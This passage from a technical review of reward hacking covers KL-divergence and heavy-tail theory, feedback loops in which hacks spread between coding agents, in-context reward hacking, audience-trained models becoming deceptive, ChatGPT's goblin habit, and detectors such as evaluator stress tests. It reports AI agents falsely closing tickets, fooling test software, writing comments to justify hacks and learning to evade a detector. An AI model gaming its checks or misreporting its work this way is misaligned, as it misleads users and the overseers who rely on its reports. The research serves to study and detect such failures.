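Either KL divergence or the number of comparisons can limit the gain in true reward. The model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing t = √(2K)/σ turns this into σ√(2K). This explains why d, the square root of KL divergence, is a natural scale for the curves. Data also limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A policy cannot expect to gain more than the best of those responses would give, and the best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

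Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model to provide the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and searched over up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two could be told apart only with the larger reward models. The rule also held, though it fit slightly less well, when random noise had changed a third of the preference labels.

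More data therefore helps, but slowly. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. If the operator increases optimisation faster than log M, the extra optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. The rule remains untested on human preferences and on policies updated by actual reinforcement learning. In place of reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues used an idealised method that reweights existing responses.

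### When searching harder makes things worse

True reward does not always peak and then fall as the search widens. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for best-of-n it depends on the candidates with the very highest scores. The paper proves that a larger n can reduce true reward only if, when all possible replies to a prompt are ranked by score, average true reward falls somewhere as the score rises. A reward model's average accuracy gives little information about the true reward of the highest-scoring replies, but with 64 candidates the selected reply comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

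They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of replies can change the average outcome by at most the full range of the true reward times

1 − (1 − δ)^n

The share of customers who received the support agent's false replies followed the same formula. A defect that affects only the top 0.01% of drafts can reach up to 0.6% of customers with 64 drafts and up to 63% with 10,000, so a test with 64 drafts gives almost no assurance about what happens with 10,000.

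The distribution of the errors determines how the true reward changes as n grows. Suppose the true reward has a maximum and the metric equals the true reward plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, increasing n keeps raising the true reward. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the true reward levels off. If extreme errors are more common than in a Laplace distribution, the true reward eventually falls back to the average of the starting policy, because very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

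Independence matters as much as the shape. Gui and colleagues show that even normal errors can push best-of-n below random selection if they are largest for bad replies. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a related case. Let correct answers have average score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, with normal distributions for both. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

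n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average. The crossover comes at about 23 candidates if the standard deviation of wrong answers exceeds that of correct answers by 0.4, and at about 270,000 if it exceeds it by 0.2. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the metric fails in ordinary use or only at a number of candidates that no operator would ever reach.

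In real data, Gui and colleagues found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. The data were public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five kinds of task and many reward models. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of the four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both question and answer. One given only the answers did best with 4 candidates on the harder problems and had lost six percentage points of accuracy by 256 candidates. These results don't contradict the decline Gao and colleagues observed, since Gui and colleagues searched over far fewer candidates.

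### Heavy-tailed errors

In the cases so far, a policy had to move some distance from its starting point before much went wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this distance is not always necessary. A score has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. With such a score, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

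The proof makes rare, extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose that the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability t^(−2), so one output in 10 billion scores above 100,000. Now change the policy so that one in 1,000 does, and leave the rest in their original proportions. The average score rises by at least 0.001 × 100,000 = 100. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^(−10)) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.015 nats

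The same increase requires less KL divergence if it comes from rarer outputs with higher scores. If one output in a million scores above 100 million, the average again rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.00002 nats.

With an exponential tail, where the probability of scoring above t is e^(−t), the top ten-billionth of outputs starts at a score of 23. Moving 0.1% of outputs into that range uses the same 0.015 nats and raises the average by about 0.02. Even the largest increase possible with 0.015 nats, which comes from shifting probability slightly towards all higher scores, is only 0.18.

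KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to risk when scores have heavy tails. Best-of-96 selection on the t^(−2) scores has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and produces an average score of about 17, whereas the targeted change has a KL divergence of 0.015 nats and adds at least 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that limits on KL divergence can fail in this way. It also shows that best-of-n stays under control for a family of moderately heavy tails, in which the highest of n scores grows no faster than a power of log n. The t^(−2) tail is heavier than any in that family.

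If the extreme scores come from errors, the system gains almost nothing that people want. In the example, 99.9% of outputs are as good as before, and the other 0.1% have huge scores for reasons that may be unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the optimised policy produces no more of what people want than the starting policy did. The term doesn't imply a disaster, but the high-scoring outputs could be harmful.

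If errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward provably grows without limit as the penalty on KL divergence weakens. Light tails alone are not enough. For example, true reward might follow a normal distribution, with widely spread errors for middling outputs and no errors for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs, so selecting for high scores does not increase true reward.

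Just because an exploit exists doesn't mean that training will find it. An output that appears once in 10 billion samples will hardly ever turn up in a training run, so training will hardly ever reward it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds. But a model that can reason about how its score is computed might work out such an output without first producing it by chance.

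### Reward models, profits and views

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Only the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, and random tokens are very unlike anything a deployed system would write.

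A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found a best score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary text. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas the exploit in the proof achieves a large gain with little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a worse one.

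If reward models have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the errors are not independent of true reward, though they note that OpenAI's own reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The evidence for light tails also comes from only two reward models, both from before 2025.

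Many deployed systems have metrics with a maximum value. A thumbs-up is a 0 or a 1, a test suite has a fixed number of tests, and the support agent's count cannot exceed 1,000 unless the agent rewrites the script that computes it. Profits, sales and views have no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Limiting the agent's reward to a fixed range would remove the extreme scores, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

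They do not measure views or sales, so the claim that these metrics are more exposed is an inference. It is plausible because a single item can attract thousands of times as many views as a typical one. But under the theorem, a heavy tail is harmful only when it is in the *errors*. If a video gets 10 million views from automated accounts, the metric has an error of 10 million, but if it gets them because people like it, the metric is working.

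Suppose an agent publishes 1,000 videos. It gives one of them 10 million fake views, and the other 999 get 1,000 real views each. That one video raises the average from 1,000 views to about 11,000. If staff review 50 of the videos at random, there is a 95% chance that the sample doesn't include it.

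## How exploitation grows in use: feedback loops

A deployed system often works with material it produced. A coding agent reads its own earlier attempts, and a chatbot's replies may become training data for its successor. If that material contains exploits, they can lead to further exploits even though nobody has increased the optimisation pressure.

### Loop gain

The loop gain, g, is the factor by which one round of feedback multiplies the exploiting behaviour. If x_0 is the amount at the start, then after t rounds

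x_t = x_0 × g^t

The behaviour dies out if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1.

Suppose the support agent falsely marks 100 tickets a day as resolved, and its operator retrains it every month on transcripts of resolved tickets. The false closures look like successes in that data, so each new version makes 30% more of them, which is a gain g of 1.3. If staff find and delete 40% of the false closures before each retraining, and the effect on the new version is proportional to the number that remain, the gain falls to 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78.

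| Months | False closures a day, no deletion (g = 1.3) | False closures a day, 40% deleted (g = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 220 | 47 |
| 6 | 483 | 23 |
| 8 | 816 | 14 |

Without deletion, the false closures double about every 2.6 months. This can't last long, because the agent handles only 1,000 tickets a day, and the gain g must fall to 1 as the agent runs out of tickets to close falsely. Staff can stop the growth by deleting only a share 1 − 1/g of the false closures, here 23%. Deleting more makes the number shrink.

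Even with a gain g below 1, the behaviour persists if something keeps producing it. Suppose the reward adds s false closures a day with each retraining, whatever the transcripts contain. The daily number of false closures then settles at s/(1 − g). With s = 20, that is 91 for a gain of 0.78 and 400 for a gain of 0.95. Reusing outputs can therefore make the effect of a small fault in the reward 20 times larger without runaway growth.

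### Exploits that spread between coding agents

The gain can be calculated from simpler quantities when agents copy from one another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains of coding agents. Each agent sees k programs by the agent before it, all of which passed their tests, and uses them as references when it writes its own. Some of these programs are hacks, which passed by fooling the test software instead of solving the problem. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs. While x is small, the share in the next round is about g × x, where

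g = k × q / u

Here q is the probability that an agent writes a hack when exactly one of its k references is a hack, and u is the probability that its program passes when none is. About a fraction k × x of the agents see a hack, and a fraction q of those write one. Dividing by u accounts for dilution by honest programs, which also go on to the next agent if they pass.

Suppose agents see five references, q is 10%, and 2% of the passing programs are hacks at the start. On easy tasks, which the agents solve 80% of the time, g is 0.63 and the share of hacks falls to 1.3% and then 0.8%. On hard tasks, which they solve 30% of the time, g is 1.67 and the share rises to 3.3% and then 5.6%. The agents are equally willing to copy a hack in both cases, but hard tasks yield fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

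Hu and colleagues produced the first hacks by training small open-weight models with reinforcement learning against test software that a program could fool. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed those tests and failed a stricter check on the same test cases. They then gave other models code from two of the trained models as references. With three references from a 14-billion-parameter model, 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, and with ten, 84.9% were. With ten references, 17.4% of Claude Opus 5's submissions and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's were hacks. Most open-weight models also had hack rates near zero, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as a low tendency to cheat.

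In the longer chains, only the first agent had learned from reward to hack. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. When Hu and colleagues kept only tasks that a given model solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains after the first agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one type of hack became substantially more common. The estimated gain for these agents was above 1 when the code they saw included comments justifying the hack.

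Such comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. The formula does not account for this change because it assumes that agents always respond the same way to a given number of hacks. If the gain can rise as an exploit spreads, an early measurement below 1 is weak reassurance.

A low gain through one channel is also weak evidence of a low gain through another. Llama 3.3 70B copied almost none of the hacked code it was given as references. But when a model that had learned to hack wrote it a plan in ordinary language and revised the plan after each attempt, Llama produced at least one hack on 40.9% of the problems. It produced none when the planner had not learned to hack.

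Reviewing code before other agents see it can lower the gain. A reviewer that accepts a fraction a of the hacks and a fraction b of the honest solutions multiplies the gain by a/b. Accepting 30% of hacks and 80% of honest solutions would reduce a gain of 1.67 to 0.63. A reviewer that rejected both equally often would leave it unchanged. Hu and colleagues derive conditions under which review turns growth into decay. When they returned a reviewer's rejections to the agents as feedback, every reviewing model they tested reduced the share of hacks in the delivered code. But even the reviewers that caught nearly all hacks rejected some honest solutions.

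How a team assigns work can strengthen the loop. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model choose one of four coders for each task, based partly on their past submissions and test results. Several coordinators chose the hacking agent more often than they chose a version of it that had not learned to hack. If the agents share their code, an agent that receives more work also supplies more of the code that others copy.

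The test software in these experiments was deliberately weak, so the percentages don't indicate how often exploits spread in commercial products. The first agents also needed both documents describing the test environment and reinforcement learning that rewarded passing. Agents with only one of the two spread almost no hacks.

### Loops within a single task

A single model can form a feedback loop with its own output. Its parameters stay fixed during a task, but its earlier output and any feedback on it become part of the input for its next step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that models can exploit a reward signal this way after deployment, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

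Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One instance of GPT-3.5 judged each essay, giving written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and another rewrote the essay in response. The two instances repeated this five times. Human raters with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same rubric, three to an essay.

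The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. A separate GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the preceding exchange, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a language model as a judge.

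Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both saw the same rounds, and wider with three rounds than with one, but it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. The researchers suggest that two instances of the same model misread the rubric in similar ways, so the rewriting moves towards text that both wrongly rate highly. Judge and human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, the category that arguably leaves the least room for misreading.

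GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human ratings of its essays were still improving towards the end. Neither result gives a loop gain, because the experiment had only five rounds and the scale stopped at 10. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by another group, using simulated readers, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets for engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

Newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of loop. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on writing code over several turns, tested models with incorrect test cases that they could not edit. The models could either keep a correct program or change it to satisfy a wrong test, and even the latest models changed it in a considerable number of cases. Training on examples with incorrect tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

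Hu and colleagues found that repeated feedback can bring out hacks that a single attempt does not. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the model received the error report, it then produced a hack in 14.5% of cases with three references and 24.9% with ten. Part of the increase may be due to task difficulty, since the model received feedback only after failed attempts, which are more common on harder tasks.

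A feedback loop within one task normally ends with that task, because the next task starts with an empty history. Shared memory lets the loop continue across tasks. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues let agents save their programs and test results for other agents to read before later tasks. Hacks spread through these records as well, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Runaway behaviour that loses reward

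Long tasks give a feedback loop more time to build up. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations. Each model ran each simulation 10 times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

| Simulation | The model's choice | Rewards and penalties |
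|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | How much to harvest from a stock of up to 20 units, which regrows faster when more is left | One point per unit harvested; a penalty for erratic harvests |
| One level to keep steady | How much to consume, while random changes also move the level | One point per unit consumed; a penalty of 10 times the deviation if the level is more than 10 from its target |
| Two levels to keep steady | How much to consume for each | The same, separately for each level |
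| Two totals to build up | How to divide up to 10 units between them | Gains that shrink as a total grows; a penalty for imbalance |

The models received each reward and penalty separately, so they had the information needed to detect a mistake. Both mostly kept a single level steady, but they did less well with the renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the stock to regrow well, whereas GPT-4o mini harvested too little and often repeated a fixed pattern. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was still harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in turn, although the stock was full.

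The most extreme failure came when GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels steady. In one run it kept both steady for several steps, then began to consume too much for one of them. From step 31 it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 units to 325 at step 99. That level should have stayed within 10 of its target but ended 10,978 above it. By then the penalty was about 110,000 points a step, while consuming 325 units earned only 325 points. In two other runs that the paper describes, the same model ended 227 and 131 above the target.

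This growth does not fit a constant loop gain. The model increased its consumption by 5 units at each step, so the ratio between successive values fell from 1.33 (15 to 20 units) to 1.02 (320 to 325 units). The excess grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The ratio can therefore be close to 1 even when the error is very large and still growing.

In the simulation with two totals, allocations stayed within the limit of 10 units a step, but the models still went to an extreme. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run dividing the units fairly evenly, then shifted towards one goal and gave it all 10 units at every step from step 11 onwards. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the reward formula, the final 10 units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if given to the neglected goal. The imbalance penalty at that step was 460 points. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a run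 where it was explicitly told that balancing the totals was beneficial.

This runaway behaviour was not exploitation, because it lowered the models' reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the simulations so that the best-rewarded actions were also the ones they wanted. A search for suspiciously high scores would miss failures of this kind.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without testing them. One is that the history drives the loop, because a language model tends to continue patterns in its input and a record of steadily rising numbers is such a pattern. The models might also default to maximising when they are uncertain, or they might have learned to put everything into one goal, which is often good enough in training that adds several rewards together. Since the tasks don't require the full history, running them without it would directly test the first explanation.

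In a forum summary of *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually did not recover once they had switched to such behaviour. Some runs went well to the end, though. The paper's excerpts show that these two models can fail this way, but it reports no failure rates, and newer models may behave differently.

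### Training on an audience's choices

Once developers train a model on people's reactions, what it learned in one round carries over to the next. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated a single round of such training in three competitive settings. Two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 readers with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

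They then compared the trained model with the original on new items. A win rate above 50% means that the simulated readers were more likely to buy from, vote for or engage with the trained model's texts. GPT-4o checked the texts for misrepresentation of the product or, in the other two settings, for disinformation. The results for the variant that used readers' comments were:

| Setting and model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
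|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models became more deceptive in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

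The training rewarded whatever persuaded the readers, who saw only the texts. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A reader who could not check the description had no reason to penalise the pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might weaken the effect.

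The percentage increases look larger than the changes in the table. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, or about three more posts in every hundred. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of deceptive pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The abstract's election figures also come from different runs, while its social media figures come from a single run.

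El and Zou checked one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports the 55.9% win rate in the simulation, but it does not test whether real audiences would push a model towards deception. When they repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again. On average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

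One round of training multiplied the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation by 2.9. If every round had the same effect, that share would reach 14% after a second round and 40% after a third. For Llama the factor was 0.7, so the share would fall with each round. El and Zou ran only one round, so their warning of a "race to the bottom" is an extrapolation.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

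The best-documented feedback loop across released models concerns the harmless word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the new model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

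The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared groups of users. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

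times the rate elsewhere. The average over all responses was only about three times the rate outside Nerdy, so a single overall count gave little sign of how strong the habit was in that one group.

The Nerdy instructions could explain some playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

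The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, because it applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the instructions. As mentions increased in responses with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

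Some rewarded replies mentioned creatures, so the model began mentioning them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. This created a feedback loop by making the model still more likely to mention creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

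After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that the leaderboard LMArena, which ran GPT-5.5 without that instruction, also saw more of these words. This is some outside confirmation that the habit was in the model itself.

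The return of the goblins in GPT-5.5 does not prove that the loop gain was above 1. Training began before OpenAI had traced the habit, so the faulty reward may still have been adding new goblins while reused replies passed on old ones. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 does not separate these two sources, so it is not a loop gain either. Removing the reward while continuing to reuse outputs would have shown whether reuse alone could sustain the habit. OpenAI sensibly stopped both, so even a later decline would not show whether it could.

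A distinctive word also makes a loop unusually easy to trace and break. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in every reply and search for them in its training data, though it still had to check the context, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The flattery that GPT-4o learned from users' ratings in 2025 has no such identifying word. The support agent's false closures are equally hard to search for, because their transcripts can end with the same message as those of solved tickets.

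## Warning signs in scores and outputs

The support agent's operator can watch totals and averages, such as the metric, audit results and reply length, even though they can't search for false closures or read every transcript. Several patterns in these figures suggest exploitation, but each can also have an innocent cause.

### Patterns in the totals

The most direct sign is a metric that rises while a held-out measure stalls or gets worse. On day B, for example, the agent marked more tickets as resolved than on day A, but the expected number of unsolved tickets in an audit of 50 rose from about 6 to about 18. Chance doesn't easily explain a change that large, but it can explain a smaller one, since most audits would find 2 to 11 unsolved tickets even if the agent behaved exactly as on day A. A flat audit result can also accompany real progress. If the agent marks 900 tickets as resolved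 instead of 800 and an eighth of them are unsolved, as before, it solves about 790 instead of 700, but the audit still finds about 6 unsolved tickets.

In programming, the usual held-out measure is a second set of tests that the agent never sees. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where they could easily cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Held-out tests also can't distinguish cheating from incompetence, because an honest attempt with a bug fails them too.

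A fall in the correlation between the metric and a held-out measure is a related warning sign. For the support agent, it dropped from 0.76 on day A to 0.28 on day B. But the correlation can also fall because the system has improved. Suppose the agent solves 970 tickets, falsely marks 25 as solved and passes on 5. It solves more tickets than on day A and makes a quarter as many false closures, but the correlation is only 0.40. Almost every ticket is now both marked and solved, so the few exceptions determine the correlation.

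Outputs may also grow longer or more alike. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained language models to score well with a fixed judge model. The models' new habits included replies 40% longer with no added information, needless bullet points and headers, and hedging phrases. Length alone is a poor detector, however, because harder questions need longer answers. Ranking replies by length put an exploiting reply above an honest one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarity is just as ambiguous, because training on reward concentrates a policy on whatever scores well, good or bad. For example, an agent that closes 60 tickets with the same message may have fixed the faulty invoice template that caused them all.

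Gains may be concentrated in one group of users or one type of task, as the goblins were among users of one personality setting. If all the extra resolved tickets are refund requests, the agent may have found a trick that works on refunds, but a repaired refund tool would produce the same pattern. The overall score can also rise without any change within groups if the mix of tasks shifts. Suppose the agent marks 90% of simple questions and 60% of billing disputes as resolved. If simple questions grow from two-thirds of all tickets to four-fifths, the overall rate rises from 80% to 84%.

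Finally, the score may jump. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a detector that flags any score above

Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of past scores. If the support agent's daily count has quartiles of 780 and 820, the limit is 940, so day B's 950 would raise an alarm. If the count instead crept up by two tickets a day and the operator kept updating the quartiles, the limit would stay ahead of it indefinitely. In 15 simulated environments, Shihab and colleagues found that exploitation emerged gradually in 67% of cases, within 10 to 20 training episodes in 24%, and intermittently in 9%. A jump can also follow a new tool, a repaired bug or a change in how the software counts.

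Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms from their detectors for reinforcement learning. In 42% of them, the agent had found a new but legitimate strategy. Naturally noisy rewards explained another 28%, and in 18% the agent was performing badly. One false alarm involved a simulated running robot that tried moving backwards early in training, which eventually made it 12% more energy-efficient. Of 50 exploits that the detectors missed, 22% had developed too slowly for methods that look for abrupt change.

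### Changing form and content separately

An operator can also test what the score responds to. Akter and colleagues propose the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes the form of a reply and its content separately and compares the effects on its score. For a language model, it has five steps:

1. Record the judge's score for a reply.
2. Write five versions that keep the meaning but change the form, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Keep the length within 5% of the original.
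3. Write five versions that keep the form but change the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.
4. Use other language models to check that each version still means nearly the same as the original, and have people review doubtful cases.
5. Subtract the average score of each set from the original score. Call the results D_form and D_content, and compute

G = D_form / (D_form + D_content)

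A high G means that the score depends more on form than on content. Akter and colleagues flag a reply when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold they chose using human-labelled examples. Suppose one of the support agent's replies scores 8.2 out of 10, while its reformatted versions average 6.7 and its reworded versions average 7.7. The drops are 1.5 and 0.5, so G is 0.75 and the test flags the reply.

In one example from the paper, the judge scored two replies 8.2 and 8.1, while people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. The worse reply lost 0.31 when reformatted and gained 0.12 when reworded, while the better one lost 0.08 when reformatted and 0.15 when reworded. The stress test therefore revealed a difference between the replies that the judge's scores alone did not show.

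But the formula has weaknesses. The reworded versions must keep nearly the same meaning, so if a judge scored only meaning, its scores would barely change with either kind of edit, and G would be a ratio of two small numbers. Akter and colleagues also describe G as lying between 0 and 1, but for the worse reply above it is about 1.6, because rewording raised the score.

For language models, the paper tested a combination of three detectors: the stress test, a tracker that watches the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and a check for invalid reasoning. The test used 1,200 human-labelled cases from four tasks, including summarisation and long answers with citations. The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that really were exploitation) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploitation that the detectors flagged). Those figures are identical to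 the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the paper's main breakdown. Other tables give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%. Exploitation occurred in 17.1% of the cases, so at the lower figures the detectors caught about 154 of 205 exploits and raised about 61 false alarms.

The stress test works only on exploits that depend on form. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of three other kinds, in which a reply stays wrong however it is laid out, and measured recall:

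| Type of exploitation | Stress test alone | Correlation tracker alone | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the judge's taste in format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user to please | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test also became less accurate when Akter and colleagues described it to models and trained them to keep exploiting the judge without reacting to the changes. Precision fell to 65.9%, and the false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

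The correlation tracker gave the early warning. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to 0.61 at the last, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters began to prefer the model's replies less than half the time. That would give a developer time to intervene, but the result may be hard to reproduce in a deployed system. The paper's protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, yet the tracker's alarms for the two judges came at checkpoints 4 and 3. Updating the correlation also requires a steady supply of human scores.

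For reinforcement learning, the stress test would change a simulation's physics slightly and check whether a high reward disappears, which would suggest that the agent was exploiting a bug. Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. These figures are weak evidence about the stress test, because the same three researchers (as Shihab and colleagues) had reported identical figures for the same number of episodes in 2025, using six detectors that did not change form and content separately. Two of the six compare the metric with a known true reward, which the operator of a deployed system doesn't have.

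### Sudden drops as capability grows

A lead time of three checkpoints is possible only if exploitation builds up over several checkpoints. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that it can instead appear abruptly as systems become more capable. (They are a different group from the Pan and colleagues who studied rewritten essays.) They trained agents in four simulations using nine metrics with known flaws, and made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The table gives one metric for each simulation.

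| Simulation | Flaw in the metric | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Average speed replaced commute time | Stopped the merging car so that others need not slow down |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Cost of treatment left out | Gave more insulin, which lowered the health risk but raised the cost |
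| Riverraid, an Atari game | Surviving without shooting replaced the game's score | Flew better, which also raised the game's score |

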